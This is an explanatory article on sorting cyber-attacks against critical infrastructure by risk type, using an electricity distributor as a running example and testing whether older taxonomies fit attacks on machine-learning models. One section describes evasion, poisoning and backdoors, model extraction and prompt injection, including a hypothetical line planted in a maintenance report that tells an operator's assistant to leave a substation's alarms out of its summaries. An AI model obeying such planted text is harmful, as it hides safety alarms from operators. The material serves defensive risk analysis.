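# Classifying cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure by risk type, and whether the categories fit attacks on AI systems

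## Cyber risk, critical infrastructure and attacks on machine-learning models

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems, such as power, water, transport and health care, whose disruption would seriously harm the public. Operators of these systems must decide which cyber-attacks to prepare for and how much to spend on each. They usually start by sorting attacks into risk types, such as denial of service or espionage. A taxonomy is a set of such categories with rules for assigning each case to one or more of them. Many taxonomies in use are older than the machine-learning models that operators now run or plan to run. People can attack those models without compromising the computers that run them, so it is unclear whether the older categories fit these attacks.

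The US legal definition of critical infrastructure dates from 2001 and is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of it.

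### A power distributor and its models

A company that distributes electricity to a few hundred thousand homes might have two networks. Its office network, which carries email, billing, customer records and planning, is information technology (IT). The second network is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as the voltage on a line. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a breaker or a valve, carries it out.

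Substations are spread across a region, so the distributor connects its control loops with a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A server in the control centre polls small computers at the field sites every few seconds or every minute, logs the replies and displays them to the operators. Commands go back the same way. Some field devices, such as protective relays, also act on their own when they detect a problem. This equipment used to be isolated and run proprietary protocols, but it increasingly uses standard operating systems and networks. In a worked example from Stouffer and colleagues, the corporate network can reach every control centre, and engineers log in to field sites remotely for repairs. An intruder who gets into a billing department's computers may therefore be able to reach the systems that control the circuit breakers.

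Machine-learning models could be used in several places here. A load forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand from the weather, the calendar and past consumption, and planners use the forecast to buy power. An anomaly detector monitors measurements or network traffic and raises an alarm when they look unusual. An assistant built on a large language model summarises maintenance logs and answers operators' questions about procedures.

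*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places uses of AI in operational technology (OT) on the Purdue Model, which groups systems into levels from field devices (level 0) up to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models typically run on levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment. Language models typically run on the business levels, possibly on data exported from the OT network. The agencies' table includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it doesn't show how many systems are deployed. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where operators follow that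 advice, an attacker who corrupts a language model mostly has to mislead the person who reads its answers.

### Risk, and why the sorting comes first

A threat is anyone or anything that could cause harm, intentionally or not, such as a hostile government, a disgruntled employee, a careless technician or a storm. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as a shared password. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. An incident is an event that harmed or endangered the system, whether or not anyone intended it.

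Risk combines two estimates. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from 2012, it is typically a function of the harm that an event would do and the likelihood that the event will occur. The simplest such function is a product:

risk = likelihood × consequence

In a hypothetical example, an electricity distributor estimates a 10% chance each year of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) on its billing computers, at a cost of $2 million. It also estimates a 0.5% chance each year of an intruder opening circuit breakers across the city, at a cost of $60 million. The expected yearly losses are $200,000 and $300,000. An assessor who grouped both as "cyber-attack" would get the correct total of $500,000 but would not learn how to reduce it. By treating them separately, the assessor can see that a firewall that removes 80% of the breaker risk is worth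 $240,000 a year, and that backups that halve the ransomware losses are worth $100,000 a year.

Events must be classified before their likelihood can be estimated, because a likelihood is a frequency within a class of similar events, and someone has to decide which events count as similar. Even an expert's guess relies on remembered cases of the same kind. Estimating consequences poses the same problem, since they depend on how the disruption spreads. Stouffer and colleagues trace how the loss of one microwave link in a grid's SCADA system could take a large generating unit offline, cut power at a substation, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that affects water treatment and gas pipelines. Some classifications base their classes on such chains, in which a fault produces an error and the error produces a failure. Other assessors use ready-made lists of risk types.

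Another common way to classify attacks is by the security property they damage. The three properties, abbreviated CIA, are confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (authorised users can reach the system when they need it). Stouffer and colleagues note that OT operators typically rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, with safety as the overriding concern. The possible incidents they list reflect this ranking: blocked data that leaves operators unable to view or control the process, altered commands or alarm thresholds, false readings that lead operators to act wrongly, and interference with safety systems.

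*The Security Assessment Domain* (de Franco Rosa, Bonacin and Jino, 2017), a survey of 80 papers, explains that researchers build taxonomies to define concepts and reduce ambiguity. The survey also found that authors use the word "taxonomy" loosely, for glossaries, plain lists and hierarchies. A glossary is of limited use to a risk assessor, who needs a rule for assigning each case to a category.

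### How people attack a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm shows the model examples, such as past weather paired with past electricity demand, and adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Developers then usually check the model on examples they held back from training. During inference, the model produces outputs from new inputs, and its parameters normally stay fixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, uses the division between training and inference as one of its main ways to classify attacks, because an attacker who can alter the training data has different options from one who can only send inputs to the finished model.

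In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input at inference so that the trained model gives a wrong output, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Someone who controls a few of the distributor's temperature feeds could shift each by a degree or two and push the load forecast down on the coldest evening of the year. The attacker does not need to see inside the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had relied on techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

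**Poisoning** usually happens in training. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial control. A plant's signals drift as its equipment and operation change, so engineers often retrain the anomaly detector on recent operating data. During retraining, an attacker feeds in signals that imitate corrupted sensors. The detector learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack. A variant called a backdoor leaves the model working properly until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

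**Model extraction and inference attacks** target information. In extraction, the attacker queries the model and uses its answers to build a copy, which need not have the same parameters as long as it behaves much like the original. An outsider with query access to the distributor's anomaly detector could build a copy and use it privately to look for traffic that raises no alarm. Extraction is therefore often a first step towards evasion.

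Inference attacks try to reveal information about a model's training data. The name does not refer to the inference stage. In the best-known kind, membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. One simple method is to compute the model's loss on the record and guess that it was in the set if the loss falls below a threshold, usually the average loss on training examples. This works because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. For a load-forecasting model, the record might be one factory's consumption history. CISA and its partners raise a related concern that voltage or flow readings that would otherwise be short-lived can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

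In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker can type the instructions to the model (direct injection) or plant them where the model will read them later (indirect injection). For example, a contractor's maintenance report could contain a line telling the distributor's assistant to leave one substation's alarms out of its summaries. The operator who asks for the morning summary would not see that line or learn about the alarms.

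Vassilev and colleagues also group these attacks by the property they damage, under headings close to CIA: availability, integrity and privacy. "Privacy" covers confidential information about the model as well as about the people in its training data. For generative models they add a fourth heading, misuse, for attacks that remove the limits an owner has set on a model's outputs. They leave attacks on the computers that host a model to the older cybersecurity taxonomies.

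*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two other ways of classifying attacks on machine-learning models, both from earlier work. The first has three axes: whether the attacker influences the training data, which property the attack harms, and whether it targets particular cases or general performance. The second classifies attacks by whether they occur during training or testing. The poisoned detector gets three labels under the first scheme and one under the second.

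### Four tests of transfer

A taxonomy made for ordinary cyber-attacks transfers to AI if it passes four tests on attacks against models.

The first is coverage, meaning that every relevant attack fits into a category. NIST similarly asks risk analysts to use a method that ensures "adequate coverage of the problem space".

The second is consistent assignment, which means that different people put the same case in the same category. NIST calls this reproducibility, the ability of different experts to get the same results from the same data. The US Department of Homeland Security ran into the lack of it in the early 2000s, when it asked states to nominate critical assets for a national database. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail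 system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one.

Attacks on models are also hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues label the poisoning of the industrial detector an availability attack, but it causes real attacks to go unnoticed, which another analyst could just as reasonably call a loss of integrity. Practitioners may not even agree on which cases are attacks on models. An earlier interview study, which Kakkad and colleagues quote, found that people at small companies mixed up ordinary security with attacks on models, and that the boundaries between the two "were often unclear".

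The third test is whether a classification separates cases when the difference matters. Evasion and poisoning can produce the same wrong load forecast, but engineers need to fix the input after evasion, because the model is sound, whereas after poisoning they need to remove the model, even if the inputs are clean. CISA and its partners put all deliberate manipulation of AI into a single row of their risk table, which is reasonable in a broad guide but too coarse for this purpose.

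The fourth test is whether a taxonomy guides operators to the right defence. A taxonomy can separate cases neatly and still fail this test, for instance if it sorts attacks by the attacker's nationality. Privacy attacks, for example, can require different defences. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record, bounds the success of membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. An operator who knows only that the risk is "loss of confidentiality" could therefore choose the wrong protection.

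A taxonomy can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the distributor tries two home-made schemes on four cases.

| Case | Scheme A: did customers lose power? | Scheme B: how did the attacker get in? |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing email brings ransomware to the billing computers | No | Phishing |
| An intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to open breakers | Yes | Stolen password |
| Someone falsifies an outside weather feed and misleads the load forecaster | No | No category |
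| A factory tampers with its own meter for months, and the anomaly detector learns the false readings as normal | No | No category |

Scheme A covers every case, and two analysts would rarely disagree about how to apply it. But it puts three very different cases in one category, and that category suggests no defence. Scheme B is better for choosing defences, since phishing calls for mail filtering and stolen passwords for a second login factor. It has no category for the two attacks on models, because neither involved a break-in. Analysts could also classify the second case inconsistently, since it fits both the phishing and stolen-password categories if the engineer lost the password to a phishing email. The distributor could make Scheme B cover every case by adding a category called "other", but would still not know what to do about the forecast.

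## Classifications based on how faults spread through a system

One of the electricity distributor's two home-made schemes recorded only whether customers lost power, and the other recorded only how the attacker got in. Reliability engineers have a vocabulary that covers how an attack starts, what it results in, and the steps in between. They developed it for worn-out hardware and programming mistakes, and later extended it to deliberate attacks.

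### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), which grew out of a committee formed in 1980, is a common reference for this vocabulary. It first defines service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure happens when service stops being correct. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

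Suppose the programmer who wrote the distributor's SCADA software forgot to check the length of substation names. That omission is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years while every name is short. Then a technician enters a very long name, and the extra letters overwrite the part of memory that holds an alarm threshold. The wrong threshold is an error, even if the operators haven't noticed it. The failure comes when a voltage passes the proper limit and no alarm sounds. If someone restarts the server before then, the correct threshold loads again and there is no failure. Avižienis and colleagues say that whether an error becomes a failure depends on redundancy, such as a second server that checks the first, and on whether the system uses the wrong value before something overwrites it.

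The chain can continue into other systems. When a component fails, the bad service it delivers is an external fault for any system that depends on it. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) gives the example of a power cut, which is a failure of the main grid but a fault for a system that runs on its electricity. Whether an event is classed as a failure or a fault therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

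In these terms, an attack is a malicious external fault. It can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance, such as radiation, that gets into a machine because the machine lacks shielding. The vulnerability may be accidental or planted, or it may result from a deliberate choice, for example when a developer leaves out a protection to save money or make the system easier to use.

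Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. The table applies these viewpoints to the forgotten length check and to an attacker who floods the control-room server with messages.

| Viewpoint | Possible values | Forgotten length check | Flood of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development or use | Development | Use |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal | External |
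| Cause | Natural or human | Human | Human |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or not | Not malicious | Malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Not deliberate | Does not apply |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | Depends on the programmer | Does not apply |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Transient |

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. For instance, lightning has no objective, intent or competence. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and say there may be others.

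Only six of the 31 fault classes are malicious. This is rather coarse for assessing cyber-attacks, because the viewpoints that separate one kind of human mistake from another don't apply to an attacker. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and opens circuit breakers would get the same entry as the flood in every row of the table, even though a limit on message rates would help only against the flood.

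The two cases differ, however, in the failures they cause. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures from four viewpoints, which are whether the content or the timing of the service is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users perceive it in the same way, and how severe the consequences are. The flood causes a timing failure because readings arrive late or stop, while the intruder's commands cause a content failure because the breakers receive the wrong instruction on time. A display frozen on its last readings is a halt failure in this scheme, and if no warning appears it is also unsignalled. That combination is dangerous in a control room because operators may mistake an old picture of a healthy grid for its current state.

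Reliability and security specialists have tended to work separately, the first on accidents and the second on attacks. De Franco Rosa and colleagues describe a 2008 attempt by Hu and colleagues to combine the two views. It divided human-made faults into those that involve unauthorised access and "other" faults. An outsider can flood a server with traffic without gaining access, so this attack would apparently be classed as "other", along with honest mistakes.

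### The System-Fault-Risk framework

The term "denial of service" shows why the two ends of the chain are easy to confuse. Security staff use it for a kind of attack, but Avižienis and colleagues use it for a kind of failure, which an overload or a broken cable could also cause. In *A System-Fault-Risk Framework for cyber attack classification*, Ye, Newman and Farley (2006) built a classification meant to separate cause from effect and help organisations plan their defences. According to Ye and colleagues, an organisation can choose effective barriers if it understands the characteristics of an attack, and can decide where to put them if it knows which assets the attack affects.

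The System-Fault-Risk (SFR) framework draws on three fields, one for each word in its name. System engineering treats a computer network as a set of interacting parts. A later book, *Secure Computer and Network Systems* (Ye, 2008), divides these parts into resources such as a processor or a network link, processes such as a running program, and users. Fault modelling adds a chain of cause and effect in which an activity changes the state of an asset and the new state alters the asset's performance. Risk assessment adds the threat that starts the activity, the vulnerability that lets it succeed and the asset that is harmed.

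Ye's book describes a threat by its objective, origin, speed and means. The vulnerability, the asset, the activity and the two kinds of effect bring the total to nine attributes. The flood illustrates how these attributes are related. Suppose the distributor's control-room server can process 200 messages a second and normally receives 50, from field sites and the operators' screens. Messages it cannot process at once wait in a queue that holds 5,000. An attacker takes over a computer in the billing department and uses it to send the server another 400 requests a second.

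| Attribute | Entry for the flood |
|---|---|
| Objective | Stop the operators from seeing the grid |
| Origin | Outside the company, by way of a billing computer |
| Speed | Fast: the queue fills in 20 seconds |
| Means | A program that sends status requests without pause |
| Vulnerability | Configuration error: the server accepts unlimited requests from the office network |
| Asset | The server's message queue (a resource) |
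| Activity | 400 extra requests a second |
| State effect | The queue grows from almost nothing to 5,000 messages |
| Performance effect | Messages wait 25 seconds, and the server drops 56% of them |

The last two rows can be calculated from the figures above them. The server receives 450 messages a second and processes 200, so the queue grows by 250 a second and fills at 5,000 messages after 20 seconds. After that, each message that enters the queue waits 5,000 ÷ 200 = 25 seconds, and the server drops 250 of every 450 that arrive. It treats all messages alike, so it drops substation readings at the same rate as the attacker's requests.

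Separating cause from effect is useful when different causes lead to the same effect. In a thunderstorm, hundreds of relays might report at once and fill the same queue. The state and performance rows would match those of the flood, but there would be no objective, and the means would be the distributor's own equipment. Blocking the billing computer stops the attacker, but to handle the storm the distributor needs a faster server or a rule that lets urgent messages go first. An assessor who filed both under "denial of service" would also combine the frequencies of storms and attacks, and so get a poor estimate of either.

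A single cause can also have very different effects. If the same 400 requests a second were aimed at the server that prints bills, they would delay some bills. *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019) says that few information security taxonomies sort events by their impact on the target, although it calls this the key question for risk assessment. The distributor's Scheme B would have the same problem.

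The second split, between state and performance, is less obvious. In the older vocabulary, a state effect is roughly an error and a performance effect is roughly a failure, and a defence can stop the first from causing the second. If the distributor gives substation messages priority, the flood still fills the queue, but the operators' readings arrive on time. An analyst would overrate this incident by recording only the full queue and miss it by recording only the performance.

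*On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) proposes a stricter rule for what counts as an effect. The attack must cause it directly and immediately, with no other change caused by the attack coming first. Under this rule, the growing queue is an effect of the flood, but the 25-second delay is not, because the queue comes first. The rule keeps attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps) tidy, but it stops too early for risk assessment, since the distributor's losses would come from the delay rather than the queue.

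Espionage fits the framework less well. A spy who copies the grid's wiring plans from the server may leave the server's state almost unchanged and its performance unaffected, so the columns that hold most of the information would be nearly empty. Avižienis and colleagues concede a similar weakness, saying that their paper does not give confidentiality the attention it deserves. The gap also matters for attacks that copy a machine-learning model.

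### What state and performance data add to detection

Existing detection methods relied mainly on activity data, such as records of network traffic and logins, and made little use of state and performance data. In a companion paper on detecting attacks, Ye used the SFR framework to analyse known attacks and wrote a profile of each one. A profile lists the activity, state and performance data to collect, the features to compute from them, and the characteristics of those features that reveal the attack. In the flood example, the data would be the length of the queue, the feature would be its average over ten seconds, and the characteristic would be a sharp rise in that average.

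Activity data alone would be enough to detect the flood, because traffic jumps from 50 messages a second to 450. A cleverer attacker might send only five extra requests a second, each asking for a year of voltage history. Traffic would then rise by just 10%, which nobody would notice on a busy day. An ordinary message takes the server 1/200 of a second, so the usual 50 use a quarter of its time. If each history request takes a fifth of a second, five of them use all of it. The server then receives 1.25 seconds of work every second, and the queue grows until it is full. This attack is much easier to detect from the state data than from the activity data.

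In a book, Ye describes performance data collected from Windows computers under eleven kinds of attack or probing, including a distributed denial of service, a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence), password guessing and two kinds of keylogger. Ye compared these data with data from normal use (text editing and web browsing), looking for changes in a variable's mean, probability distribution, correlation with its own earlier values, and wavelet pattern (its variation on short and long time scales).

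Text editing and web browsing differ too much from control-room work to show how well these profiles would work on OT. A SCADA server polls the same sites at the same intervals all day, so its normal state should be easier to learn than an office computer's. But storms and switching operations disrupt that pattern, and a false alarm would be most unwelcome then.

An infrastructure operator also has to follow the chain of effects beyond the computer. A delay of 25 seconds is a performance effect for the server, but the distributor's loss depends on what happens to the grid in that time. On a quiet night, probably nothing would happen. During a fault on a main line, an operator who acts on old readings might reconnect a damaged cable. A version of SFR for infrastructure would need at least one more link, from computer performance to the state of the physical equipment. *Cyber attack profiling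 towards critical infrastructure using modified system fault risk framework* (Ahmed, 2017) adapts SFR for this purpose, but it is an undergraduate project at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and gives little reason to choose the framework over better-tested ones.

### Sorting by the source of the trouble

*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), written at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives managers a checklist, which they often need before an account of how one failure causes another. It sorts risks by source into four classes: actions of people, systems and technology failures, failed internal processes, and external events. The classes draw on a definition of operational risk in Basel II, a set of international banking rules. Bankers wanted a category for losses that come from running a bank rather than from bad loans or falling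 markets, and the same four sources also suit computer systems.

The four classes contain 13 subclasses and 57 elements. Technology failures, for example, divide into hardware, software and integrated systems, and the hardware elements are capacity, performance, maintenance and obsolescence. External events include earthquakes, pandemics, lawsuits, failed suppliers and fuel shortages. Four of the 57 elements concern deliberate harm: fraud, sabotage, theft and vandalism. The taxonomy covers much that an attack-centred list would miss, such as a process that assigns nobody to read the alarms. But it groups most of the attacks that security staff would distinguish into the same few categories.

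Cebula and Young also use "error" differently from the reliability engineers. For them, a mistake is a wrong action by someone who knows the correct procedure, and an error is a wrong action by someone who doesn't. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between accidents and incompetence, but call both faults. An operator that combined the two schemes without a glossary would soon confuse the terms.

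The flood fits at least three elements. It is sabotage or vandalism, depending on whether the attacker chose the server with inside knowledge or picked it more or less at random. It also exposes a lack of hardware capacity, which Cebula and Young define as the inability to handle a given load. The unlimited access from the office network falls under security settings, a software element. Cebula and Young expect such overlap, writing that risks can cascade, with a risk in one class triggering a risk in another, and that the analysis of a single risk may need elements from several classes. They give no rule for ordering the elements or picking the main one, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the flood could report it to the board differently, one as a people problem and the other as a technology problem.

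The taxonomy is better than SFR on defences. Its appendices match its elements with security controls from NIST's catalogue for US federal agencies. An assessor who has marked "security settings" can look up the controls that deal with settings, and one who has already bought a control can look up the risks it addresses. SFR gives reasons for choosing a barrier but leaves more of the choice to the analyst.

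### Measuring how far a failure travels

None of these schemes quantifies consequences. Gunn (2022), in *Quantifying Consequences of Externally Induced Failures Propagated Through Systems*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tries to do so while a system is still being designed and changes are cheap. Gunn argues that the usual methods of failure analysis are hard to apply to most kinds of attack because they rely heavily on probabilities. The thesis first sorts attacks by whether they introduce signals, energy or physical material into the system, then presents the failure path length method.

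The designer draws the system as a set of functions, such as "distribute electrical energy", with arrows for whatever passes between them. Next the designer picks an attack, assumes that it disables one function, and follows the arrows to find every other function that fails as a result. The consequence is the share of the system that has stopped working:

consequence of an attack on function *f* = functions that fail ÷ all functions

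The designer repeats this for each function and looks for the highest values. Gunn applied the method to an electrical power system with one source and two sets of loads. Attacks on many functions in the original design disabled between 81% and 98% of the system. Gunn then added a second power source to the design, and the highest value fell to 31%.

The method counts functions without weighing their importance, which limits what this fall can show. Suppose the distributor's control system has eight functions: measuring, sending readings, processing them on the server, displaying them, issuing commands, sending commands, moving breakers on command, and tripping breakers automatically when a relay detects a fault. A flood that disables the server's processing also stops the display and all three command functions, so it scores five out of eight, or 63%. An attack that disables only the automatic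 tripping scores one out of eight, or 13%, yet it could leave a short circuit burning uninterrupted. A designer who relied on the score alone would wrongly protect the server's processing before the automatic tripping.

The improved score also assumes that an attack disables one function at a time. Avižienis and colleagues write that identical spare equipment protects against physical faults because hardware components tend to fail independently. It does not protect against a repeatable design fault, which every copy shares, so engineers need spares with separate designs. An attacker who finds a flaw in one controller can use it on an identical one a moment later, and two power sources with the same controller would then fail together. Gunn's 31% is better read as the result of losing one function than as the maximum damage.

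*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes a way to deal with combinations. The analyst draws attacks, accidental faults and defences in one tree and uses formal logic to put questions to it, such as whether an attack alone is enough to cause a failure or whether other faults must occur as well. One of the case studies is a smart grid. For the distributor, a simple version might read:

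operators lose the display = flood AND standby server down AND rate limit missing

The flood alone is then not enough. If the standby server is down 5% of the time and the rate limit is missing 10% of the time, and the two are independent, a flood succeeds in 0.5% of cases. An attacker who knows this will wait until the standby server is down for repairs, so the independence assumption no longer holds.

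### One flaw in several classes

Bishop and Bailey (1996) objected in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* that the same security flaw can fit more than one class, and their objection applies to most of these schemes. They wanted each flaw to have a single place, just as every biologist puts an animal in the same kingdom, phylum and so on down to its genus. An analyst could then count the flaws in a class and see where efforts to remove them should go. Bishop and Bailey classified two flaws under three earlier schemes, known as PA, RISOS and Aslam's, and found that each flaw could go into more than one class under all three. The choice of class depended on the analyst's viewpoint and on the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail the analyst looked at.

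The long substation name shows how this happens. Someone reading the SCADA program sees a failure to check input. Someone looking at the memory sees a boundary error, because the program wrote past the end of the space set aside for names. The software's architect might call it a design error, because a label and an alarm threshold should never have been stored next to each other. None of them is wrong, but if likelihood is a frequency within a class, they will arrive at different likelihoods from the same records.

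SFR's multiple attributes remove part of the problem. Analysts no longer have to argue over whether the flood is "a denial of service", "a configuration error" or "an attack from the office network", because each description has its own row. In many disputes about classification, people are probably answering different questions and believe that they disagree.

The objection still applies within a single row. Ye's list of vulnerability types includes input validation errors, boundary condition errors and design errors, and the long-name flaw fits all three. This overlap is expected because most types on the list match classes in Aslam's scheme, one of the three that Bishop and Bailey criticised. The asset row has a similar weakness. The table for the flood lists the message queue as the asset, but another analyst could choose the whole server or the operators' display. That choice would also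 change how the effects are classified, since the 25-second delay is a performance effect if the asset is the server but a cause if it is the display.

Using more attributes also gives analysts more chances to disagree. If two analysts agree on each of nine attributes 90% of the time, independently, they agree on all nine only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time. The 90% is made up for illustration, and measuring the real figure would require a trial in which several people label the same attacks. Partial agreement is still useful, because analysts who disagree about the attacker's objective can agree that a rate limit is missing and add one. In a single-label scheme, analysts who choose different labels have no partial agreement to act on.

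A rule about the order in which analysts work would help more than adding attributes. If analysts agreed on the system boundary and the asset before filling in the state and performance effects, the flood would have far fewer possible descriptions. Avižienis and colleagues need such a boundary to tell a fault from a failure. The rule would not settle the vulnerability type, because the three readings of the long name all concern the same server.

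For that row, Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, suggested instead breaking each vulnerability down into small parts called primitive conditions. Bishop hypothesized that a vulnerability cannot arise if the defender keeps its conditions from holding, even if nobody knows about it. For the long name, the conditions might be that the program does not check the length and that surplus letters can reach the threshold. The programmer, the memory specialist and the architect could all accept that list, and removing either condition would prevent the missed alarm. Bishop's conditions describe only the weakness, so the distributor would still need the state and performance rows to decide which weakness to repair first.

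## Classifications based on what attackers do to control systems

Analysts who use SFR or another fault model start from the system and work out what could go wrong inside it, whereas those who build attack taxonomies start from the attacker. Some collect records of real attacks and group the behaviour they find. Others go through a system part by part and work out what someone could do to each one. Records leave out attacks that nobody has tried or noticed, while a part-by-part search turns up attacks that may never happen. Readers can rarely tell from a list of categories alone which method produced it.

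### From attacker to objective

John Howard developed an early taxonomy of this kind in a 1997 doctoral thesis, using the records of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to attacks on the internet. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) summarises the taxonomy, in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, gains access to a computer, and achieves a result that serves an objective. Each of these six elements has its own categories.

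| Step | Howard's categories |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Hacker, spy, terrorist, corporate raider, professional criminal, vandal |
| Tool | Physical attack, information exchange (including tricking people), user command, script or program, autonomous agent (such as a worm), toolkit, distributed tool, data tap |
| Vulnerability | Design, implementation, configuration |
| Access | Unauthorised access or unauthorised use, reaching running programs, files or data in transit |
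| Result | Corruption of information, disclosure of information, theft of service, denial of service |
| Objective | Challenge or status, political gain, financial gain, damage |

Howard meant the sequence to guide defenders as well as record-keepers. An attacker needs a complete path from the first row to the last, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking that path at any point.

Howard tried the scheme on 4,299 incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1989 and 1995. The tool categories overlapped, since a toolkit contains scripts and someone has to type a command to start it, so Howard classified each attack by the most sophisticated tool used. This made the categories mutually exclusive but left the simpler tools out of the record.

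The larger problem was missing information. About 45% of the incident records mentioned a specific vulnerability, 18% a tool and 10% a result. They contained very little about attackers or objectives. CERT/CC's staff recorded what they needed to help victims, and they could fix a vulnerability without knowing who had exploited it. In *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, Daigle (2001) found Howard's scheme satisfactory for use by the US Air Force, but also found that the organisations responsible for this kind of data collected only some of what the taxonomy requires. Respondents to Daigle's questionnaire seemed to prefer a 1998 revision by Howard and Longstaff, which separates events, attacks and incidents.

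The difference between an attack and an incident affects any estimate of likelihood. Howard defined an attack as a single unauthorised attempt, successful or not, and an incident as a group of attacks that belong together because of their attackers, sites, techniques and timing. An incident stays hidden only if every attack in it goes unreported. If victims report each attack with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for an incident of *a* attacks:

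P(incident reported) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*a*

In one Defense Department study, the chance *p* that a single attack was reported was about 1 in 140. At that rate, an incident of ten attacks has a 7% chance of reaching CERT/CC, and one of 1,000 attacks is almost certain to. Working from roughly 1,200 reports, Howard estimated that there were between 1,200 and 17,350 incidents in 1995, depending on how many attacks an incident contained. The calculation assumes that attacks are reported independently, which is doubtful because an administrator who ignores one attack will probably ignore the next. Howard's conclusion that CERT/CC heard about most of the severe incidents is still plausible, since those involved dozens of sites and many administrators.

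### Sorting by the part attacked

Howard's four results all concern computers and information, not physical equipment such as breakers or pumps. *A Taxonomy of Cyber Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Zhu, Joseph and Sastry, 2011) deals specifically with control systems, and sorts attacks by whether they hit the hardware, the software or the communication stack (the layers of protocols that carry messages between devices). *Devil in the Detail* (Duque Anton, Hafner and Schotten, 2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues also compared industrial security with ordinary IT security and considered which security objectives matter in industry.

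For the electricity distributor, changing the trip setting on a relay would be an attack on hardware. Exploiting the missing length check in the SCADA program would be an attack on software, and forging a "breaker closed" message would be an attack on communications. The scheme is convenient for assigning work because a distributor with an inventory of its equipment can go through the list item by item, and each item already has a team responsible for it.

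Zhu and colleagues' three groups (hardware, software and protocols) are less convenient for describing an intrusion, because intruders move from one part of a system to another and a single intrusion could fall into all three. Duque Anton and colleagues looked at past industrial malware and found that attackers commonly break through the perimeter, move sideways towards the control system, and then carry out their purpose. An attack that starts with a clerk opening a malicious attachment is also hard to place, because the clerk is not hardware, software or a protocol.

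### ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, the catalogue that most control-system specialists now use. It sorts what attackers have done in real intrusions into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an immediate goal, such as getting into the network, and a technique is a way of reaching it, such as an email with a malicious attachment. A separate catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

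ATT&CK first covered office networks. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon*, a notice to water utilities, explained that the later industrial version was based on attackers' goals, such as disrupting a process, destroying property or harming people. Two tactics in the industrial version have no real equivalent on an office network. Attackers "impair process control" when they make equipment do the wrong thing, for example by sending it commands. They "inhibit response function" when they stop alarms, safety systems or operators from correcting the problem.

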